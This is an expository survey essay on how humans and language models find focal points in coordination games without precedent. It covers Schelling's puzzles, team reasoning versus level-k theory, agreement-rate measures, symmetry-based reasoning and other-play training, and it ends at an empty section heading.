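# Reasoning and Recall in Finding Focal Points for Unprecedented Coordination Problems

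## Focal points and games without precedent

Coordination without communication is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Two or more players must each choose without talking beforehand, and they do well only if their choices fit together. People face this problem when they lose each other in a crowd. Programs that run on large language models face it when several copies of one model, or models from several companies, work on the same job without being able to communicate.

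Suppose two players in separate rooms must each name a European capital, and both win if they name the same one. Europe has more than forty capitals, so random guessing would nearly always fail. Many pairs would still succeed, because Paris and London come to mind long before Vaduz does. Now suppose the same players each see a sheet of five newly invented symbols and win if they mark the same one. Random guessing would succeed one time in five, but no symbol is famous. To do better, the players have to find something on the sheet that will lead them both to the same symbol, such as the order of the symbols or the fact that only one has a closed loop.

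A language model is in much the same position. Paris appears many times in its training text, but the five symbols cannot appear there at all. When choosing among the capitals, the model can give a recalled answer, which is an option already prominent in what it has learned. For the symbols it needs a derived answer, which comes from applying a rule to features of the game. An unprecedented game is a coordination problem for which the training text contains no customary answer.

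### Why equilibrium theory leaves the choice open

Both cases are pure coordination games, in which all players gain if they choose the same option and none of them cares which option it is. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) present a five-option version as a 5×5 payoff table, where each player gets 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise.

Game theorists usually predict play by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If both players mark the third symbol, either player's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 if they switched, so the pair is an equilibrium, as are the other four matching pairs. If one marks the third symbol and the other the fifth, either could gain by switching to the other's choice, so that pair is not an equilibrium. The equilibrium test rules out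 twenty of the twenty-five outcomes, but it gives no basis for choosing among the remaining five, because they all have the same payoffs and carry the same risk.

Ballestero and colleagues prove that if players ignore what the options are called, the only way of playing that treats all options and both players alike is for each player to choose at random with equal chances. With n options, this gives a 1 in n chance of winning, which is also the most a player can guarantee whatever the other does. For a whole number between 1 and 100, the chance is 1 percent. Yet Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that people asked to match on such a number often converge on 1, 50 or 100. Any success above the chance rate has to come from something other than the payoffs.

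### Schelling's focal points

The standard account of how people manage this comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) described a series of puzzles he had given to what he called an unscientific sample of respondents. In one, they had to name heads or tails and would win if their partner named the same. Thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails. In another, they had to meet somebody in New York City without having agreed on a place or being able to communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and when they also had to guess the hour, nearly everyone picked noon. Schelling remarked that the choice of station might reflect the respondents' location in New Haven, Connecticut.

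All these puzzles are difficult because they involve a regress. Each player wants to go where the other will go, but the other will go wherever they expect the first to go, and so on. A focal point ends this regress. It is an option that players expect each other to choose because it stands out, though the payoffs do not distinguish it. Schelling lists many things that can make an option stand out, including analogy, precedent, accidental arrangement, symmetry, geometry, and what the players know about each other. Later theorists disagree about how salience works. What stands out also depends on who is playing. Ordinary people lost on a circular plain might head for its centre, but only people with some mathematics would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular one.

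Prominence is not enough for people to coordinate on an option if several options are prominent in the same way. Schelling gave some respondents a map with a single house and many crossroads. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each chose a different one.

These maps are early examples of an unprecedented game. In the best known, two parachutists land in unfamiliar country, each with the same map, and have to find each other quickly. No custom told anyone where to go on that particular map, yet seven of eight respondents chose the bridge. The sample is tiny, and a bridge is a familiar kind of thing even on a strange map, but the result suggests that people can sometimes find a focal point on the spot. Schelling doubted that they do it chiefly by reasoning. He thought logic usually helps only after imagination has picked out a clue, and wrote that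 "poets may do better than logicians at this game".

### Measuring agreement

To compare players one needs a number for how well they coordinate. The usual one is the agreement rate, also called the coordination index: the probability that two independent players choose the same option. If n players have answered, and m_j of them chose option j, then

agreement rate = Σ_j m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

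The formula follows from drawing two players at random. The first has chosen option j with probability m_j/n. Of the remaining n − 1 players, m_j − 1 have also chosen it, so the second draw matches with probability (m_j − 1)/(n − 1). Multiplying these probabilities and summing over all options gives the rate.

In Schelling's coin game, for example, 36 of 42 players chose heads and 6 chose tails. The sum is 36 × 35 + 6 × 5 = 1,290, and n(n − 1) is 42 × 41 = 1,722, so the agreement rate is 0.75. This is lower than the 86 percent who chose heads because a player who chose heads can still draw a partner who chose tails.

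An agreement rate of 0.75 is a modest success with two options, where random choice already gives 0.5, but would be an excellent one with five. Aharon and colleagues therefore also report a normalised score, which is the agreement rate multiplied by the number of options. Random choice then scores 1 on average regardless of how many options there are, and perfect agreement scores the number of options. The coin scores 1.5 out of 2, whereas the same rate over five symbols would score 3.75 out of 5. The options can't be usefully counted for an open-ended question such as "name any city in the world", and Ballestero and colleagues use the plain rate there.

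### How a model arrives at its answer

Much of the disagreement about whether reasoning helps a language model answer such a question depends on which ways of answering are compared. A direct answer is a choice made without any written reasoning. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out first, which can change the choice because each new word depends on the words before it. Most models will produce one if prompted. A reasoning-trained model has learned to reason at length before it answers through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Many such models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they think before answering. Aharon and colleagues, for instance, ran OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models at low, medium and high effort.

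Ballestero and colleagues compare reasoning models with non-reasoning models, but in the coordination task they asked every model to think thoroughly before answering, so some of the non-reasoning models may well have written a chain of thought too. Different models also vary in size and training data, not just in how much they reason. Varying the effort setting within one model is a cleaner comparison, though it leaves out direct answers if the lowest setting still involves some thinking.

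Some developers show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, so Aharon and colleagues limited their main analysis to models whose full chain of thought is visible.

### Self-play and cross-play

How well a model coordinates depends on its partner. Self-play pairs an agent with itself, and cross-play pairs agents developed independently. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where agents that train together can settle on habits that other agents don't share. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that must avoid a collision by swerving left or right. Each training run settles on a side more or less by chance, so robots from the same run pass each other safely but crash half the time when paired with robots from a different run.

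The line between self-play and cross-play is a little harder to draw for language models, because nobody trains two copies of a chatbot together to play a symbol game. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) count it as self-play when two instances of one model get the same prompt and differ only in their roles. They generally reserve cross-play for two distinct models. But when a model writes a whole strategy as a computer program, they also treat pairing two programs that the same model wrote on separate occasions as a form of cross-play, since the programs may behave differently.

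High agreement in self-play can be poor evidence of coordination. Without the randomness that developers normally allow in a model's choice of words, two copies given the same prompt would always give the same answer, however arbitrary. A model that always takes the first item on a list will also match its copy perfectly if both see the same list. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models in self-play and rotated the action labels so that this habit would not be mistaken for coordination.

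A model can agree with its own copy far more often than with a different model. Suppose one model answers Paris 90 percent of the time and London otherwise, and another does the reverse. Each would match its own copy 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but they would match each other only 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The gap is much smaller for real models on familiar questions. When Ballestero and colleagues asked sixteen models in November 2025 to match on things like a city, a colour or a flower, the average agreement rate was 72 percent for a model with its own copy and 53 percent for two different models. Human pairs matched 31 percent of the time.

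Two different models may still belong to the same family, meaning a set of models from one developer that share a lineage, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or Qwen. Models in a family probably share much of their training data and method, and Aharon and colleagues found that groups of models from one family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups. Agreement between a large Qwen and a small one is therefore weaker evidence of a generally recognisable focal point than agreement between a Qwen and a Claude.

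### Three ways to lack a precedent

In economics, a precedent is often something that happened earlier in the same game. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, study players who face a coordination problem repeatedly and use precedents as focal points to reach agreement and keep it. A game played only once has no earlier rounds, so any precedent has to come from the wider culture or, for a model, from its training text. A game can also lack this kind of precedent, in several ways that leave the players with different information to reason from.

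The simplest case is a game with a familiar form but new labels for the options, such as the five symbols. Players can't choose among the symbols directly from memory, but they both see the same sheet, so they can still coordinate if they both hit on the same selection rule, such as "take the first" or "take the odd one out."

A new structure can make a game unprecedented even when every word in it is familiar. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) describes a task in which two models try to choose the same word, with three versions that make increasing demands on keeping track of who knows what. Some words belong to one player or the other, and one is shared. A player who chooses their own word risks a mismatch if the partner doesn't give way, and choosing the shared word avoids that risk. Players have to work this out from the structure of the game rather than from the words themselves.

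Hayler and colleagues use a differently structured game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off without losing points, but nothing settles whether "on" means cat or dog. Such a pairing is a convention, which is arbitrary and works only if both players use the same one. If Bob has to guess the convention, the pair scores zero on average. Alice can instead give up 5 points to remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal and guarantees the pair a total of 5. This is a safe fallback, an action that earns less than perfect coordination but needs no shared convention.

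The hardest case is when the players share no labels. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine two strangers who must pull the same one of ten levers to earn a point. Without common names or positions for the levers, the players can't rely on a description like "the third from the left", so they have a one in ten chance of matching. Suppose one lever is instead worth 0.9 points and the other nine are still worth 1. If both players choose at random among the nine, they earn 1/9 of a point on average, or about 0.11. The 0.9-point lever is the only one both can identify, and if both pull it they earn 0.9 every time. Treutlein and colleagues call this setting label-free coordination. They contrast it with the New York question, where each meeting place has a meaning from outside the game. In the label-free setting, players can use only the game's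 abstract structure, including its symmetries.

Experiments often fall in between. If an experimenter shuffles a list separately for each player, the players share the names but not their order. They can no longer coordinate by taking the first name listed, but they can still take the first in alphabetical order. Whether a model can derive a good answer depends a good deal on which features its partner can also see.

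This raises two questions about language models. The first is whether reasoning, either in a chain of thought or through reasoning training, raises the agreement rate when there is no customary answer to recall. The second is whether models from different families work out the same answer. These are separate questions because a model could reason its way to an answer that only its own copies share. Hayler and colleagues record a failure of roughly this kind in Cat and Dog. Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either convention, then settled on "light on" for cat as the usual reading. GPT-5.2, as Bob, reasoned that the natural convention was "light on" for dog.

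## The difference between recalling an answer and deriving one

Two people asked to match a stranger's choice of capital city may both name Paris for different reasons. One writes down the first capital that comes to mind. The other thinks of Lisbon first, because she grew up there, but decides that a stranger would be more likely to say Paris. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) distinguished the ways an option can stand out in *The Nature of Salience*, and later experimenters have largely kept their terms.

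An option has primary salience for a player if it comes to mind first, or appeals most, when the player has no reason to match anyone. This can happen because the option is famous, because the player likes it, or because of a personal memory. An option has secondary salience if a player expects it to have primary salience for the other player. Players can reason to higher orders by asking what the other player expects them to choose. An option has Schelling salience if a rule singles it out, whether or not it would have come to anyone's mind first.

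Suppose the options are tulip, rose, daisy and spanner. A player who likes tulips might pick the tulip if she has nobody to match. If she has to match a stranger, she might pick the rose because she guesses that most people would. Or she might notice that the spanner is the only option that isn't a flower and pick that, even though hardly anyone would pick a spanner for its own sake.

The tulip and the rose are recalled answers, and the spanner is a derived one. Choosing the rose takes some thought about the other player, but only to work out which option is already popular. The match between derived answers and Schelling salience is a bit rough. Ballestero and colleagues' example of Schelling salience is choosing the Eiffel Tower as a place to meet in Paris. The tower is unique, but a language model could name it from memory without applying any rule.

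Mehta and her co-authors compared people who were just picking an answer with people who were trying to match a partner. Those trying to match agreed more often, so primary salience alone can't explain how people coordinate. The extra agreement could still come from secondary salience or from Schelling salience, and there are two rival theories about which one produces it.

### Two accounts of how people match

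Cognitive hierarchy theory, also known as level-k theory, explains choices by players' guesses about their partners. Level-0 players don't think about their partner and take whatever strikes them. A level-1 player assumes a level-0 partner and chooses what that partner seems most likely to take. A level-2 player assumes a level-1 partner and chooses what that partner would choose, and so on. In a matching game, everyone above level 0 therefore chooses the option they believe a level-0 player would favour. With the flowers and the spanner, they would probably all choose the rose. Whether they match depends on whether they agree about what a level-0 player would take.

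In team reasoning, a player asks "What should we do?" She considers rules that both players could follow, works out how well the pair would do if both followed each one, and plays her part in the best. When the options are several flowers and a spanner, "Choose your favourite" would often lead the players to different objects, but "Choose the thing that isn't a flower" would always lead both to the spanner, so she chooses it. In standard game theory, by contrast, a player asks only what she herself should do, and the answer depends on what her partner will do. A team reasoner has to regard the pair as something that can choose.

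Cognitive hierarchy theory and team reasoning can both explain the easy cases. *Testing team reasoning* (Thom, Afzal and Gold, 2023) begins with a game called Hi-Lo, in which both players get 2 if they both choose Hi, 1 if they both choose Lo, and nothing if they differ. Almost everyone chooses Hi. Standard game theory can't explain this, because both matching pairs are Nash equilibria. In early versions of cognitive hierarchy theory, level 0 chooses at random, so a level-1 player expects to earn 1 from Hi and 0.5 from Lo, and so chooses Hi. A team reasoner chooses Hi because the pair does best if both choose it.

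Level-k reasoning and team reasoning give different answers to a puzzle of Schelling's. There are four cards, three showing a 10 and one showing a 9. Each has a different pattern on its back, which the players can't see, and the cards lie in a different order for each player. The players earn the number on the card only if they choose the very same card. A level-1 player assumes the partner chooses at random, so any particular ten is worth 10 × 1/4 = 2.5 and the nine is worth 9 × 1/4 = 2.25. The level-1 player therefore takes a ten, and so does everyone at higher levels. A team reasoner compares rules that both players could follow. If both take a ten, they have a one in three chance of taking the same one, which is worth about 3.3. If both take the nine, they get 9 for certain, so the team reasoner takes the nine. The nine corresponds to the 0.9-point lever in Hu and colleagues' example.

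But a player who takes the odd card hasn't necessarily worked this out. Suppose there are five tens and a single 1. Two players who both take a ten earn 10 × 1/5 = 2 on average, and two who both take the 1 earn 1. A sophisticated team reasoner takes a ten, while a naive one, who follows the rule "pick the odd one out", takes the 1. If the odd card had been a 9, both reasoners would have taken it.

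### Amsterdam and Nottingham

*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham, that tested the theories against each other. Participants received lists of names with one of three instructions. Pickers chose any item they wished, guessers tried to say what a picker had chosen, and coordinators tried to choose the same item as another coordinator.

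Picks measure primary salience and guesses measure secondary salience. If cognitive hierarchy theory is right, coordinators should choose much as guessers do, because both groups are trying to predict what an unreflective person would pick. If many coordinators choose an item that few guessers name, they must have reached it some other way.

One Amsterdam list was Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Mannheim is the only one that isn't a capital. Seventeen percent of guessers named it, slightly below the 20 percent expected by chance, but 44 percent of coordinators chose it. One Nottingham list was Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome. Calais was the only non-capital, but 61 percent of coordinators chose Paris, as did 51 percent of guessers. The Amsterdam experiment strongly supported team reasoning, while the Nottingham experiment supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

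In each place a large majority used the same way of finding a focal point, which Bardsley and co-authors took as a sign that people can judge which way a situation calls for. But the two groups also had different lists. Paris may stand out to most people far more than Berlin, Prague and Rome do, whereas no capital on the Mannheim list stands out as much from the rest. Players in Nottingham had a good answer they could recall, which players in Amsterdam may have lacked.

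Other experiments haven't clearly favoured either theory. *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2017) discusses two games by Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, and each theory fails badly on one of them. Players had to match but each had a favourite outcome, so these were not pure coordination games. In the first game, matching on the first option paid the players 10 and 9, on the second 9 and 10, and on the third 9 and 8. The first two options are mirror images, so a pair asking what "we" should do could settle on the third, but only 5.6 percent of players chose it. In the second game, the third option paid each player 9. Cognitive hierarchy theory predicts that nobody above level 0 would choose it, but 69 percent of players did.

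For games without a conflict of interest, the evidence leans somewhat towards team reasoning. Van Elten and Penczynski, cited by Isoni and colleagues, studied players' reasoning directly and found team reasoning more common in pure coordination games and level-k reasoning more common where interests conflicted. Bardsley's later test in *Focal Points Revisited* found that the most common behaviour was team reasoning, not a best response to a partner who plays at random.

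If people use team reasoning, it should be more common among those who feel that they and their partner belong together. Thom and colleagues tested this on 632 online participants with card games like Schelling's. They failed to create a group feeling, but people who felt closer to their partner did make slightly more of the choices expected from team reasoning (a correlation of 0.18). Surprisingly, in a laboratory follow-up, about 46 percent of people playing with strangers followed a team-reasoning strategy, against 21 percent of those playing with friends. Thom and colleagues suggest that the friends used what they knew about each other to predict each other's choices. They compared friends with strangers only after the fact, so this finding is tentative. If it holds, people are less inclined to look for a good rule when they can remember something about their partner.

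### Famous options crowd out the odd one

Fame seems to have a similar effect, and the evidence is better. Gneezy and Rottenstreich, in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (2024), gave students in San Diego three cards naming two American presidents and a Chinese city. Each player shuffled the cards face down for fifteen seconds, turned them over and chose one, so a rule like "take the first card" could not help them match. Players who matched earned $5 each.

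The city is always the odd one out, but the names varied in how well known they were. James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce are obscure presidents, and Tianjin is less famous than Shanghai. Other students picked freely and then guessed what somebody else had picked. A further group had to find the item that was different, and earned money if they and their partner both chose the one an earlier participant had judged to be different. The table gives the percentage who chose the city in each condition.

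| Options | Picking freely | Guessing a pick | Trying to match | Looking for the different one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 48 | 46 | 64 | 87 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 40 | 51 | 38 | 92 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 27 | 16 | 22 | 80 |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 71 | 76 | 74 | 94 |

When all three names were obscure, 64 percent of the players who were trying to match chose Tianjin. Their normalised score was 1.41 out of 3, which means that two of them would agree about 47 percent of the time. When all three names were famous, the choices spread out almost evenly and the agreement rate was 33 percent, the same as chance. The two rows with Tianjin make the most striking comparison. The city is the same and it is the odd one out in both, but its share falls from 64 to 22 percent when Lincoln and Washington replace Buchanan and Pierce. (The row with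 Shanghai and the obscure presidents can't separate the theories, because Shanghai is both the famous item and the odd one.)

When the experimenters told people to look for the different item, 92 percent found Shanghai (last column). This rules out the simplest explanation, that people didn't notice the difference. The players who were trying to match could presumably see it just as well, but most of them didn't think of using "choose the different one" as their rule.

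The same thing happened with photographs of three women and one man. When all four were unknown, 57 percent of players trying to match chose the man, compared with 35 percent when all four were celebrities. Only 25 percent chose an unknown man among three famous women. In a small pilot study with airlines, which the students mostly neither liked nor disliked, 82 percent identified jetBlue as the different one, but only 20 percent chose it when trying to match. This suggests that fame can draw people away from the odd one out even when they don't particularly like the famous options.

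Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that famous options lead people away from team reasoning and towards guessing each other's favourites. One of their results fits this less well. If players trying to match were simply choosing what they thought was the popular pick, they should have chosen Shanghai about as often as the guessers did, but 38 percent chose it, compared with 51 percent of guessers. The groups had 58 and 109 people, so the gap may well be due to chance. Some players may also have given up and chosen at random when no option was clearly ahead.

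They also read the Amsterdam result less favourably than Bardsley and co-authors did. They accept that people sometimes use team reasoning when famous options are present, as the 44 percent who chose Mannheim apparently did, but they object that there was nothing to compare that share with. It might have been much higher if Mannheim had appeared with four obscure English towns, or if the instructions had been to find the different item.

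Practice helped players match by giving them a precedent to recall, rather than by teaching them to choose the odd item. In a third experiment, some groups chose among Jennifer Lawrence, Scarlett Johansson and Adam Driver for seven rounds. Players had a new partner each time and saw after each round how everyone in the session had chosen. The median share of pairs who matched rose from 37 to 85 percent, but the share of players choosing Driver, the only man, fell from 22 to 13 percent, because most groups converged on whichever name had been popular early on. Other groups got a different list in each round, so they couldn't reuse an earlier favourite. Their median fell from 42 to 34 percent. They chose the odd item more often in the fifth and sixth rounds, but this had faded by the seventh.

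A test with famous options can therefore be misleading about what a language model is able to derive. A model that chooses Lincoln may still be able to find the odd item and use it when nothing on the list is famous. We can't tell from the human data whether models show the same effect as the students.

### Hard cases for the distinction

Suppose two players must match on one of five invented words, Velk, Brano, Tisk, Omru and Dapo, and both choose Brano because it comes first alphabetically. Since neither of them invented alphabetical order, one could say that they recalled the answer rather than derived it.

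But they remembered the rule. Nothing they had learned favoured Brano itself, and if the experimenter changed its first letter to Z, they would switch to Dapo. That is enough for the answer to count as derived. If the rule also had to be new, almost no human answer would count, and neither would the choice of Mannheim.

Memory probably matters more in the choice of rule. A team reasoner who compares rules by how well the pair would do finds a tie between "first in alphabetical order", "last" and "the middle one". If both players choose "first", they are presumably relying on the habit of starting lists at the beginning. They have found a focal point among rules rather than among words. So a derived answer can still depend on shared culture, and it may fail with a partner who has different habits.

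Another difficulty is that a direct answer isn't necessarily a recalled one. A model does a lot of computation before it produces its first word, and some of that computation may apply a rule. A model that answers "Brano" at once may therefore have compared the first letters of all five words. An experiment that compares direct answers with chains of thought measures what writing out the reasoning adds, so it could find no difference even if the model had reasoned in both cases.

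A chain of thought can also mislead in the other direction, since a model may settle on an option and then write a justification for it. Some results from Ballestero and colleagues suggest a loose connection between what models write and what they choose. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy or a person substantially changed what it wrote about that partner, but on average had little effect on the outcome. In a version that rewarded players for giving different answers, models often wrote, correctly, that they should choose something obscure. They still gave the same answer as their own copy 27 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for pairs of humans.

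Neither result shows that the reasoning had no effect. A model could rightly conclude that Paris is the best choice with either partner, and two copies that both look for an obscure city may find the same one. A more direct check is to change the feature the model gives as its reason. If it writes that it chose Brano because it came first alphabetically, but still chooses that word after it is changed to Zrano, the stated reason can't have determined the choice.

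### What a good test needs

A test of derivation needs a condition in which players have no incentive to match. This matters more for models than for people, because copies of a model often agree without trying to. When Ballestero and colleagues asked for any valid answer, each of their sixteen models was substantially more likely to give the same answer twice than two people were to agree. If a model agreed with its copy 70 percent of the time when asked for any valid answer and 75 percent when asked to match, only the five-point difference would show a response to the incentive.

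Even those five points might be recall. A player who picks the tulip for herself and the rose for a partner has responded to the incentive without deriving anything. A guessing condition like the one in Amsterdam and Nottingham helps distinguish recall from derivation. The experimenter asks what another player would pick, then checks whether players choose an option that a rule singles out more often in the matching game than in those guesses. It also helps to tell some players explicitly to find the different item. If they can't, their failure to coordinate on it is weak evidence about how they choose a rule.

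The picking condition can also miss derived answers. A model that always takes the alphabetically first word derives each answer, but it will choose the same word whether or not it has a partner, so its agreement rate won't change. To detect this kind of derivation, the experimenter has to change the options.

Distinguishing recall from derivation requires relabelling as well as the separate shuffling used in San Diego, which only stops players from matching by position. Relabelling changes the names but not the structure of the game. A player who keeps choosing an old name wherever it appears is probably recalling the answer, while one who chooses whichever name now has the relevant feature is probably deriving it. New labels can also stand out by accident, because a 7 or an A may attract choices for reasons unrelated to the game. Averaging over many random sets of labels is safer than relying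 on one.

The material should also be absent from published experiments. The lists with Mannheim and Calais have been in print since 2010, with the results and an explanation of why a team reasoner would choose Mannheim. Researchers have since put these questions to language models, and a model trained on the article could give the team reasoner's answer from memory. New cities would prevent this, but the model might still remember the lesson that one should choose the odd one out. Schelling's cards can test for this. With three 10s and a 9, both the lesson and a calculation of the pair's expected earnings lead to the 9. With five 10s and a 1, the lesson still leads to the 1, but the calculation leads to a 10.

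## What can be derived from the structure of a game

Suppose five identical boxes stand in a row on a table, and two players win a prize if they open the same one. Each player may walk up to the table from either side, and neither knows which side the other will choose. The players can't rely on "the leftmost box", because from opposite sides they would open boxes at opposite ends. But the middle box is the same from both sides, so both players can find it.

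### Options that can trade places

The middle box is special because of the symmetry of the row. A symmetry of a game is a way of swapping its options that leaves unchanged everything the players can both refer to. Seen from the other side of the table, the first and fifth boxes trade places, as do the second and fourth, but the row looks the same. Two options belong to the same class if some symmetry puts one in the place of the other. The two end boxes form one class, the two boxes next to them form another, and the middle box is in a class by itself.

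A player who reasons only from a game's structure can narrow the options to a class, such as the two end boxes, but can't choose within it, because any argument for opening one end box applies equally to the other. If both players decide on an end box, each has to pick an end at random, and they match half the time.

A row of four boxes has no middle box, only two classes of two, the ends and the inner pair. Whichever class the players settle on, they can match at most half the time. If five boxes stand in a ring on a round table, and the players may sit anywhere, turning the table can put any box in the place of any other. All five then form one class, and the players match one time in five. The ring has some structure, since each box has two neighbours, but this is true of every box.

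One formula covers all three cases. Suppose the first player chooses a box from class c with probability p_c, the second does so with probability q_c, and the class has |c| members. Then

chance of matching = Σ_c p_c q_c / |c|.

The players' chance of coordinating is highest when both settle on the smallest class, where it is 1 divided by the size of that class.

| Arrangement | Classes | Best chance of matching |
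|---|---|---|
| Five in a row | two ends, two next to the ends, one middle | 1 |
| Four in a row | two ends, two inner | 1/2 |
| Five in a ring | all five together | 1/5 |

When options have different payoffs, players should compare each option's payoff divided by the size of its class. In the lever game of Hu and colleagues, this makes the 0.9-point lever the best choice. It would still be the best choice at 0.12 points, because each of the other nine levers has an expected payoff of 1/9 of a point.

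Marking one of the boxes can help players coordinate, but it can also give them more than one good answer. If one box in the ring is red, it has a class to itself, while its neighbours form a pair and the two far boxes form another. The players can now match every time by choosing the red box. If one end box in the row of five is red, the row has a direction, and every box is in a class of its own. The middle box was the only candidate for a meeting point before, but now the red box would also do, so the players have to agree on which to use.

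The number of classes in a game depends on which features the players share. The payoff table of Ballestero and colleagues is the same for the row and the ring, because it records only whether the players matched. Swapping any two options leaves the table unchanged, so all the options form one class under it. This is why Ballestero and colleagues could prove that players who ignore labels must choose at random with equal chances. No player can guarantee more than a 1 in n chance of matching, because a partner who chooses this way has a 1 in n chance of matching any choice. The players in the row can do better because they also see where the boxes stand.

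Aharon and colleagues use the same idea to ask when two players with different notions of salience will still agree. They give each player a function that scores how much each equilibrium stands out. They require only that equilibria in the same class, called an orbit, get the same score. If exactly one class has a single member, they take it to be the focal point. If several classes have a single member, as in the row with a red end, the players must also agree on which one scores highest.

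The first case needs more than equal scores within a class, because a player could still give the highest score to the two end boxes. The formula for the chance of matching gives a player who wants to match, and expects the partner to reason similarly, a reason to prefer a class of one. Aharon and colleagues also point out that adding a little random noise to the scores would break any tie, but the players would need the same noise, which would already be a form of coordination.

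### Precedents and other-play

Haller and Crawford studied players who meet repeatedly and don't know how a partner will respond to a game with several equally good equilibria. This uncertainty limits how closely they can coordinate their choices, but the first round can create new differences.

Suppose there are three identical boxes, and each player sees what the other opened. If they match in the first round, the box they both opened now stands out from the other two, and they can keep returning to it. If they miss, the box that neither opened stands out, so they can both open it next and match for certain. In some of Haller and Crawford's examples, it can even be worth sometimes using a dominated strategy in the early rounds, one that is never better than some alternative in that round, for the chance to create a useful precedent.

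Thirty years later, Hu and colleagues turned symmetry into a training method for artificial agents, which they called other-play. In ordinary self-play, an agent learns to do well with a partner that has picked up the same habits. In other-play, the trainer relabels the game at random for each agent in every episode, using the game's own symmetries. If J is the score that two policies earn together, π¹ and π² are the policies of the two agents, and φ is a random relabelling, the agents learn to maximise

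J_OP(π) = E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ].

In the lever game, an other-play agent that always pulled the same 1-point lever would match its partner only one time in nine. It therefore learns to pull the 0.9-point lever, which stays the same under every relabelling. In the experiment, self-play agents earned 1 point during training but failed to coordinate with agents from other training runs, while other-play agents earned 0.9 in both settings.

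The relabelling must preserve the structure of the whole game. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot heading for a goal in the middle of a room. Flipping the room upside down is a symmetry only if the commands "up" and "down" are also swapped. Their method must also be given a list of the symmetries, which is easy to write for ten levers but could be hard for a game described in ordinary prose.

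They argued that other-play is the best learning rule that designers could agree on if their agents share no labels. Treutlein and colleagues pointed out that this argument tacitly assumes that only one policy scores highest. Their counterexample is a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain 1 point if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other chose. In the first round they can only choose at random. If they choose different levers, they have to choose at random again. If they choose the same lever, they can match again either by both repeating their choice or by both switching.

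If both players follow the same plan, whether repeating or switching, they earn half a point on average. They average zero in the first round, then gain a point in the second in the half of games where the first round matched. If one repeats and the other switches, they lose a point in those games and average minus a half. Separate training runs learned both plans about equally often, so agents from different runs would average about zero, no better than guessing. With two levers, a match creates two classes of one, the lever both players pulled and the lever neither pulled. That leaves too many candidates, as the red paint did in the row. With three boxes, repeating would have been the only certain choice.

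Treutlein and colleagues repaired other-play by adding a tie-breaking function. Each designer trains several policies, scores them with a randomly generated neural network that all the designers share, and keeps the policy with the highest score. Treutlein and colleagues proved that this method is optimal when players share no labels, and it came close to the best possible result in their experiments. They were still dissatisfied with it, because designers who have to agree on a random network in advance could simply agree on a lever instead.

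They also considered a more natural tie-breaker. Players might share a bias towards simple plans, and repeating seems simpler than switching. They proposed a new version of the problem in which designers may share general ideas but not random seeds, parameters or code, and admitted that the line between an idea and a detail is vague. Companies that train language models separately are probably in roughly this position. Goyal and Janssen ask more broadly how far perfectly rational players can ensure coordination by learning, and examine Haller and Crawford's paper as one attempt to answer this. If the two-lever game is typical, rational players may still need a shared preference for repeating.

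### Rules that use labels

When both players can see names or numbers, every option differs from every other in some way, so each forms its own class and symmetry is rarely the problem. The players still need a selection rule, and there are many to choose from.

Some rules put the options in order and take the first, such as alphabetical or numerical order. Aharon and colleagues use four further properties from a catalogue by Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster (2000):

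- **Uniqueness:** the option is the only one with some property.
- **Uniqueness complement:** it is the only one without some property.
- **Centrality:** it is a central point around which the options are symmetric.
- **Extremeness:** it has the most or the least of some feature.

The first two are hard to distinguish because the same word can fall under either heading, depending on how a player describes it. For example, the only word with a vowel is also the only word not made entirely of consonants.

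Suppose both players see these five invented codes in the same order: KRD-68, TOV-52, BZQ-84, WGM-16, NPH-97. They win if they choose the same one. No code is famous, and each of the following rules picks exactly one.

| Rule | Code |
|---|---|
| First as listed | KRD-68 |
| First in alphabetical order | BZQ-84 |
| Smallest number | WGM-16 |
| Largest number | NPH-97 |
| Middle number | KRD-68 |
| Middle in alphabetical order | NPH-97 |
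| Only code with a vowel | TOV-52 |
| Only odd number | NPH-97 |

All five codes appear in the right-hand column. If each player picked one of the eight rules at random and followed it perfectly, each could give a sound reason for their choice, but their chance of matching would be only (2² + 1² + 1² + 3² + 1²)/8², or 25 percent. If they picked codes at random instead, it would be 20 percent.

A question from the Nottingham experiment has the same difficulty. The options were the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. Only 2000 doesn't begin with 19, and it was the most common answer among people guessing what somebody else would pick. Aharon and colleagues report that language models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Both answers are unique among the options, but people and models relied on different properties.

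### Choosing a rule is another coordination game

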